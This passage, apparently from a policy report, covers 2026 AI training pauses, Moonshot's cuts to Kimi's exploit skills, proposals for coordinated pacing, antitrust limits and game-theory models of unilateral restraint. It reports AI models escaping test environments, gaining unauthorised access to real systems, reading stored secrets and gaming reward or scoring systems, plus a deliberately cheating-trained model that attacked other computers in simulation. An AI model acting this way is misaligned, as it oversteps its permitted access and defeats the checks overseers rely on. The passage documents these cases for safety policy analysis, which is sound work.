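OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its test records for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, the earliest in April. The models had reached the internet because an outside testing environment was set up incorrectly. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in a test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

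On 31 August Anthropic explained how it had responded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause, covering only RL in the higher-risk environments and the cybersecurity evaluations. By the end of August the company had resumed most RL, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

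Anthropic used the time to build a system that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It adapted a version for training, because a model that earns rewards while being monitored may learn to avoid detection. It also moved high-risk internal tests to more secure systems, and asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed.

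The same account described several earlier acts of restraint. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its scoring system. In April, it stopped all changes to its main RL environments for about a month while it checked them for tasks that a model could complete by cheating. It found problems in more than 10% of them.

To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test system and attacked other computers. Several of Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations, which supports the company's view that checking the environments made its models safer. The result also makes the July incidents more awkward for Anthropic, which acknowledged that the check had missed some flawed environments and that these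 might have contributed.

In April, Anthropic started a security effort that took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. Researchers moved from training to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned this reassignment alongside the training pause, but the reassignment was not a response to the July incidents.

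These efforts show that a company can slow part of its work to prevent an accident, not just in response to one. But they also gave Anthropic better models and protected it from theft, so they are only partly evidence of sacrifice for the common good.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

In October, Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit security flaws but did not delay the model's release. During training, the company had found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting these flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in RL (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

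It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run its own code on the target. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The released version was still far more dangerous than the previous model, K3, which solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

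The reduction mattered for Moonshot's goal, even though it looks small. The company said it did not want to release downloadable models that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The cuts kept Kimi from beating a rival downloadable model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Moonshot also justified the release by noting that Kimi remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument and shares its weakness, which is that the danger Moonshot considers acceptable rises as rivals' models improve. People who download the model can also train it further, so they may be able to restore some of the missing ability.

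The commercial cost was probably low. On a test of coding agents, Kimi scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot had other reasons to be careful about hacking. K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up answers online, and a week before the launch China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

### Which restraint a policy required

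Only OpenAI's restrictions on Astra had a clear basis in a scaling policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. The company acted as soon as it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, without waiting for confirmation.

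Even there, the policy left OpenAI a lot of control. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards, but it stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. In one post on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the safeguards were good enough for release, so Astra was never officially a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

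The two-week pause in RL seems to have been discretionary. It was not limited to Astra, and OpenAI said it now needed to go beyond the current framework, which it planned to revise.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release was also discretionary. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, the model's system card stated that the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The commenter was disputing the claim that this showed the policy had failed to restrict a dangerous model. The alternative reading was that the model posed a specific danger outside the policy's scope. Both views have some merit, because Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, so the policy did not cover the danger that worried the company most in April.

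Anthropic likewise did not cite a policy requirement for its summer pause. It presented its measures as pacing within a company, which it described as choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. It distinguished this from pacing across the industry, which needs coordination with governments. Moonshot described its cuts as an aim for its downloadable models.

These cases support Karnofsky's view that a company can hold back without having promised to. They also show the disadvantage of leaving the decision to companies, since each one chose what to stop and when to start again.

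### What rivals did, and where the companies stood afterwards

Two of the leading American developers probably held back some training at the same time, without any public agreement. On 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. Four days later OpenAI announced its own pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as diverging. Anthropic did not reveal until 31 August that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the incidents. Its earlier statement may still have been true, because a partial pause is different from one that covers its most capable models. But anyone who relied on that statement would have thought OpenAI was holding back alone.

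OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in had a clearer effect on Anthropic than OpenAI's pause did. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and stop its cybersecurity tests within two days. A company can apparently get a rival to take precautions by revealing a danger the rival may share, even if the two don't trust each other.

The pauses did not keep either company out of the market for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it first said that the model might be Critical.

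Both companies were still at the front in November. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Another Google model had briefly taken first place in late October. In May, Axios had described the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI as roughly equal, so their position relative to each other had changed little. Moonshot did well too. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on another Artificial Analysis index, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

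These rankings show that the companies stayed at the frontier despite restraint on this scale. They can't show how much restraint affected the companies' positions, because nobody knows how the companies would have ranked without it, and each of the two American companies released further models between the summer and November.

### What the short pauses test

The summer pauses show that competition does not always prevent developers from stopping. Two companies interrupted some of their most advanced training even though they were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. But a long pause could hurt a company far more, because it could erase the company's entire lead.

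The pauses also covered only part of each company's work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* (2026) accused the labs of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models. The September launches support the claim that this work continued, but they don't show that the pauses were insincere, because both companies had said they would resume after fixing particular problems.

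Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents had read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems. A company would want to secure its systems after that even if it cared nothing about the rest of the world. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. In terms of the two-lab example, the careless company directly bore part of the loss from its own carelessness.

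Anthropic's decision to limit who could use Mythos Preview and Moonshot's decision to restrict one of Kimi's skills are better evidence that developers will act on a danger to others, since neither followed a break-in on the scale of OpenAI's. However, neither company gave up much general capability.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. That would avoid stopping longer than necessary, but it depends on who decides whether a company has met the standard. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and on how difficult it is to check a model's alignment inside a company.

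Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. That criticism is only partly fair. Both companies had isolated risky work more strictly, though many of their other new measures detect bad behaviour once it has begun.

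His first complaint is harder to answer, because neither company had told its rivals in advance what kind of accident would make it stop RL, or for how long. Anthropic revealed its pause after it had resumed most of the work, and OpenAI's announcement of 18 August described its two-week pause as already completed. By the time competitors could have slowed down in response, little of either pause was left.

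## June to December 2026: Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

Before the summer's training pauses began, Anthropic asked for a way to slow down together with its rivals. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development and might eventually design its own successors without human help, which they called recursive self-improvement. They argued that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ..." so that society and safety research could keep up.

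Their evidence came largely from inside the company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark cautioned that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. But if AI does speed up research, a developer that pauses alone falls further behind, because a rival that carries on gets more done in each month of the pause.

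### Why Anthropic wanted its rivals to stop too

Favaro and Clark conceded that one lab could pause immediately. They thought this would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause, because it would change which company led without starting the wider public deliberation they considered missing. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

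The point about the front-runner holds only if the pause lasts longer than the company's lead. The point about deliberation is stronger, since one company can't convene governments or make its competitors negotiate, though its pause might persuade some of them to try.

In their account, a joint pause would need several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

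Verification is the hardest part of a coordinated slowdown. Detecting a training run is harder than detecting most weapons programmes, because a run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the equipment has many innocent uses. Verifying that a company is keeping an agreement is harder still. A company that secretly continued could also take the lead. Favaro and Clark cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. They added that such verification systems had taken decades to build, and that there would not be that much time with AI.

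Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This was close to the conditional commitment that protesters had been requesting since 2025, but it was not a promise. Such a slowdown also depended on verification systems that nobody had built, though the Anthropic Institute pledged to help develop them.

Favaro and Clark had asked for the ability to pause, which would require Anthropic to give up far less than pausing would, but some readers took their post as a call to pause immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also drew attention to the timing,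 since Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing a few days earlier.

OpenAI took a different position that week, which Jason Wolfe, who works there, later summarised as leaving the pace of progress to democratic processes instead of individual labs. That would give a slowdown more legitimacy than a deal among executives would, but it also gives a company a reason to keep going until a government acts.

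### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

The employees' petition of 28 July brought these positions together. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why people who disagreed about the timing of a slowdown could all sign. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) likewise describes the tools as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

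A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Just under half of the signatures came from Anthropic. By a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 546 people there had signed, about 9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

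Both leading companies endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that its work on recursive self-improvement pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials. The letter therefore partly reflected company policy, so it is weaker evidence of an employee revolt than the number of signatures might suggest.

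Critics objected that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, said this criticism had merit, as did complaints about naivety towards China and about companies seeking rules that would suit them. Each lab could have stopped its own work, but none could have stopped the others, and the signatories were asking for help with that. The objection has more force against a company that won't take even easy precautions until everyone else does.

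Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too weak. He called it decent by the standards of 2024 but said it played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was small or overwhelming. He also doubted that "security measures", one of the things the letter sought more time for, could restrain machines that were improving themselves.

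Mowshowitz largely agreed with Soares about the danger but found him too harsh, because vaguer wording had attracted more signatures. The vagueness may cause trouble later. Someone worried about models breaking into other companies' computers and someone worried about extinction can both want the ability to slow down but disagree about when to use it and for how long.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, became more optimistic after the letter. For that project, he had estimated the chances of several broad responses to advanced AI, and he now raised the odds of the more careful responses. He stressed that the numbers were guesses.

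### Amodei's three steps

By September, the proposals called for slowing down soon. On 3 September, five legislators behind frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not regard the framework as a substitute for laws.

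Nine days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

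He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
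- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let evaluators confirm that they had, but not to stop training models. He thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He considered current models an excellent subject for research, and believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

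Altman and Musk responded favourably. Hassabis had already said in January that he would support a pause if everyone joined, and Berkowitz reported that the four largest labs were now willing to put safety above growth, even if that meant sacrifices. But Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement among technology companies, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found that policymakers around the world were also divided.

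### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but thought the industry should not be in charge of the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A rule that slows every company by the same amount keeps them in the same order, which benefits whichever is ahead. Elaborate safety requirements may have a similar effect, because a large company can pay for them more easily than a new one.

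This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain everything. Altman and Musk supported the proposal even though Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic. Whether a slowdown favors the leader also depends on the rule. A limit on only the most capable models lets followers continue at full speed until they reach it, so the leader loses its advantage, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress preserves that advantage. A proposal's backers should therefore say which kind of limit they mean, since "pacing the frontier" could describe either.

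In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to Huamani and Chan. Karpf also disputed Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and he thought monitoring without such penalties would achieve little.

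### What would make an agreement hold

The two-lab example from the beginning shows how large a penalty for cheating would have to be. When the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, each gets 47.5 if both hold back, but a lab that secretly races while the other holds back gets 76.5, a gain of 29. If inspectors are certain to catch a cheat, a fine of 29 is enough to remove the incentive. If they catch only half of all cheats, the fine has to be 58, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be 290, nearly three times the value of the whole prize. It would have to be higher still if a catastrophe would prevent anyone from collecting it.

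Fast detection can partly replace the fine. Suppose the labs earn their payoffs evenly over a one-year agreement, and the honest lab goes back to racing as soon as it discovers the other cheating. The cheating lab gets the high payoff only until its rival finds out, and the payoff from a mutual race, 40, for the rest of the year. With these numbers, cheating isn't worthwhile if the rival finds out within about ten weeks. Verification therefore deserves as much attention as punishment, especially between countries, where neither side can easily fine the other.

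In an assurance game, verification only has to give each lab enough confidence that the other is cooperating. Embedded evaluators could help if they report to rivals or the public, but they help less if the company can keep their findings confidential. According to its October post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions.

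Inspectors also need something definite to measure. A limit on the computing power used for training is fairly easy to express as a number, but better methods let a developer get more from the same computers. A fixed pause is simple too, but it may end before the danger does. Amodei's standard of adequate time for safety work is closer to what people want, but someone has to judge what is adequate. A company and its inspectors could disagree about that in good faith, and such disagreements also give an excuse to a company that wants to cheat.

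An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, and some critics consider that reason enough to reject it. The objection is strongest against a long slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead would disappear after a year. By then the frontier would have advanced by six months of normal progress instead of twelve, so the slowdown would have delayed it by six months. If the Chinese labs moved at three-quarters speed, perhaps because they had less new American work to learn from, the lead would last two years and the delay would be twelve months.

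On these numbers, a slowdown among democracies could provide the year or two that Amodei wants only if rivals also slowed or the lead were longer. He addressed both possibilities by proposing talks with China and continued restrictions on chip exports. These aims conflict to some extent, since China may be less willing to discuss a joint limit while the United States is trying to hold it back. But China may also have more reason to accept a limit if it expects to fall further behind.

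### Whether competitors may legally agree to slow down

Real companies, unlike the teams in the 2013 race model, have to consider antitrust law before agreeing to be more careful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious kinds, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. A promise by two labs to delay their next models could look like an agreement to restrict output.

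An agreement between labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. Labs could still argue that a shared safety standard makes their products better or more trustworthy, and courts are usually more receptive to standards than to limits on output. It would be much riskier for labs to argue that they agreed to compete less because competition is dangerous.

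A company that decides entirely on its own to pause makes no agreement, so it avoids this problem. A public offer to pause if rivals do is less clearly safe, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated even unaccepted invitations to collude as unlawful. Companies take less risk by jointly asking for a law, since US courts generally protect lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* therefore chose a legally safer route than a direct agreement between their employers.

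*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had proposed a scheme triggered by tests for dangerous abilities. When a developer's model fails the tests, the developer pauses certain work and the others learn of the discovery. They pause related work, study the danger and put safeguards in place, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. Unlike a general moratorium, this scheme begins with a particular finding. In an earlier survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

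Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. The last column of the table applies the antitrust rules above to each.

| Version | How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, if the decisions are really separate |
| Agreement | Developers agree in advance when they will pause | High without legal protection |
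| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all agree to pause if any model fails | Still an agreement, but the auditor can keep rivals from seeing each other's secrets |
| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and a pause after failure | Low, because companies are obeying a law |

The version of a coordinated slowdown that would do most to solve the collective action problem without a new law is also the most exposed to antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett considered antitrust an especially important obstacle. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised antitrust when he signed the employees' letter.

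Informal government support would not by itself protect a coordinated slowdown from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not escape liability for a price-fixing scheme just because officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants an antitrust defence, but only for purposes connected with national defence. The Justice Department can also issue a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers or competitors could still sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses.

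### The White House Accord

The government's first response was an agreement on internal safety procedures that did not include a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted four layers of controls and audits and left open the possibility that Congress would later turn them into law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary and based on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

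The Accord did not limit the pace of development or penalize companies that broke it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

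The Accord was easier to sign because it was weak as a slowdown. Promising to audit themselves doesn't require companies to give up revenue to a rival, and it raises fewer antitrust questions than promising to delay their models. The audits could still be useful in an assurance game, but only if rivals saw and believed the results, so a report to a company's own board wouldn't be enough.

Amodei saw more in the Accord than its critics did, and wrote in November that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but countries that learn of each other's accidents might check for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

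### The proposal for a speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning the idea into law, with legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of the frontier. He still rejected stopping or pausing AI development, which he called infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

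The speed limit, the most concrete of these proposals, would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. He also reported that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This suggests that the delay affects how soon Anthropic builds a more capable model as well as when it releases one.

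A waiting period slows progress more when progress is already fast. Suppose a new generation of models takes 90 days to develop, and the wait adds its full length to that time. A 14-day wait would reduce output from about four generations a year to three and a half, and a 90-day wait would halve it to two. If AI shortened development to ten days, even a 14-day wait would cut output from about 36 generations a year to 15. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. A short wait would therefore have little effect at today's pace, but it would serve its purpose of restraining a sudden acceleration.

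A waiting period is also easier to verify than a general duty to be careful, since an inspector can check whether a model was used in research before a certain date. Deciding what counts as a new model is harder. A developer might update one model continuously, or argue that a slightly improved version doesn't need a new waiting period. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, because a company could otherwise use a model internally for months before announcing it.

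Investors did not seem to regard Anthropic's own limits as a great sacrifice. The company had gone public by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, according to Parekh. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected stronger safety practices to help the company. But a 14-day wait is a smaller concession than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

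The difference is consistent with his view of the collective action problem. A company can accept a small disadvantage by itself and a larger one if its rivals must accept it too. Amodei argued that even small voluntary steps can spread, for example through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After several recruits have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This gives competitors a selfish reason to copy a safeguard that helps them hire. Hiring pressure is less likely to make them copy a delay that puts them at a disadvantage, unless researchers care enough about the delay to change jobs.

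Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may give legislation a better chance than it had in September. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Parekh expected China and freely downloadable models to remain the main points of conflict. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed about both all year.

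## 2025 to 2026: What game models and experiments say about one firm slowing down

A law that slows every developer is most valuable if one company achieves little by slowing down alone. Several game models from 2025 and 2026 can be used to estimate how much one company would achieve. The estimates range from nothing to more than half of what joint restraint would achieve, depending mostly on whether the danger comes from the single most advanced model or from every lab's work, and on how rivals respond.

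### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the highest level of AI capability that people can handle safely, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The hazard is the chance of that disaster per unit of time.

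A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate, β, when its rival's does. Each firm's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both keep exactly to the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other keep to the threshold, or pause if they are slightly above it. If they are too far above it, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race. When one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down at the time that is best for it, or doesn't slow down at all.

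In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits, but it adds λ to the chance per unit of time that profits end. Joint pacing therefore pays more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, λ would have to be above 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

A firm that speeds up while its rival keeps to the threshold gains more than this, because its own growth rises by (1 − g)α, or 0.15, and the rival does nothing to offset it. The extra gain doesn't last, because the rival can see the speed-up and respond. Pacing can therefore hold even when λ is below 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it is an equilibrium when λ is 0.05 or higher, the same point at which it starts to benefit both firms.

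Whether racing is also an equilibrium is a separate condition, and it depends on the 0.15 figure. Suppose a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will race regardless. By slowing down, the leader gives up 0.15 of growth and avoids a hazard of λ for as long as its lead lasts. If λ is above 0.15, slowing down is better even against that rival.

| Hazard above the threshold (λ) | What can be an equilibrium |
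|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

When firms can see each other's progress, this model has no equivalent of the prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.05, both firms prefer racing, although the rest of the world may not. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both prefer pacing and can sustain it, but only if each expects the other to cooperate, as in an assurance game.

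In one of the paper's numerical examples for that middle range, with different parameters, a leader with a small lead keeps to the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then joins it, both are permanently safe. If the rival races on, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing throughout. Giving up a larger lead would reduce the payoff more. A firm that is level with a racing rival achieves nothing by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier.

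Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys an AI system, after a fixed lag, so it can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the parameters above, time measured in years and future profits discounted at 20% a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about four years if λ is 0.10, but only about eight months if λ is 0.06. At the lower value, a one-year lag would bring the dilemma back, because both firms would still prefer pacing but neither could rely on the other to do it.

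Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. Their extension probably understates the harm from secrecy, because they assume that a model is dangerous only once deployed, and in the July break-in the danger came before deployment.

### Three labs competing for a prize

Gan (2026) quantifies the effects of unilateral restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps 5% of its computing power for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that develops AI more slowly usually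 knows more about safety by the time its models become dangerous.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Gan measures each lab's reluctance to slow down by the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which it would accept another month of delay. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, this threshold is 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from receiving profits a month later. For a racing lab, it is 8.3 points. Of the increase, 0.5 points arise because the lab ignores the two-thirds of the hazard from its own speed that falls on the other two labs. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

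The common rule therefore produces a far slower takeoff. The table also includes a rule that may delay the labs by no more than a year, and a case where only one lab adopts the slowest pace.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
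| Common rule, delay of up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction that would occur if every lab followed the same rule. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. A lab that cuts its research to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at that level. Cutting to 5% lowers the risk to 65%, compared with 40% under a common rule.

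Most of the benefit from one lab pausing alone does not depend on how its rivals respond. Under Gan's formula, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61% if the rivals carried on as before, and to about 68% if they raced as fast as the model allows. The risk falls because each lab is responsible for a third of the danger, and a lab that pauses removes most of its third.

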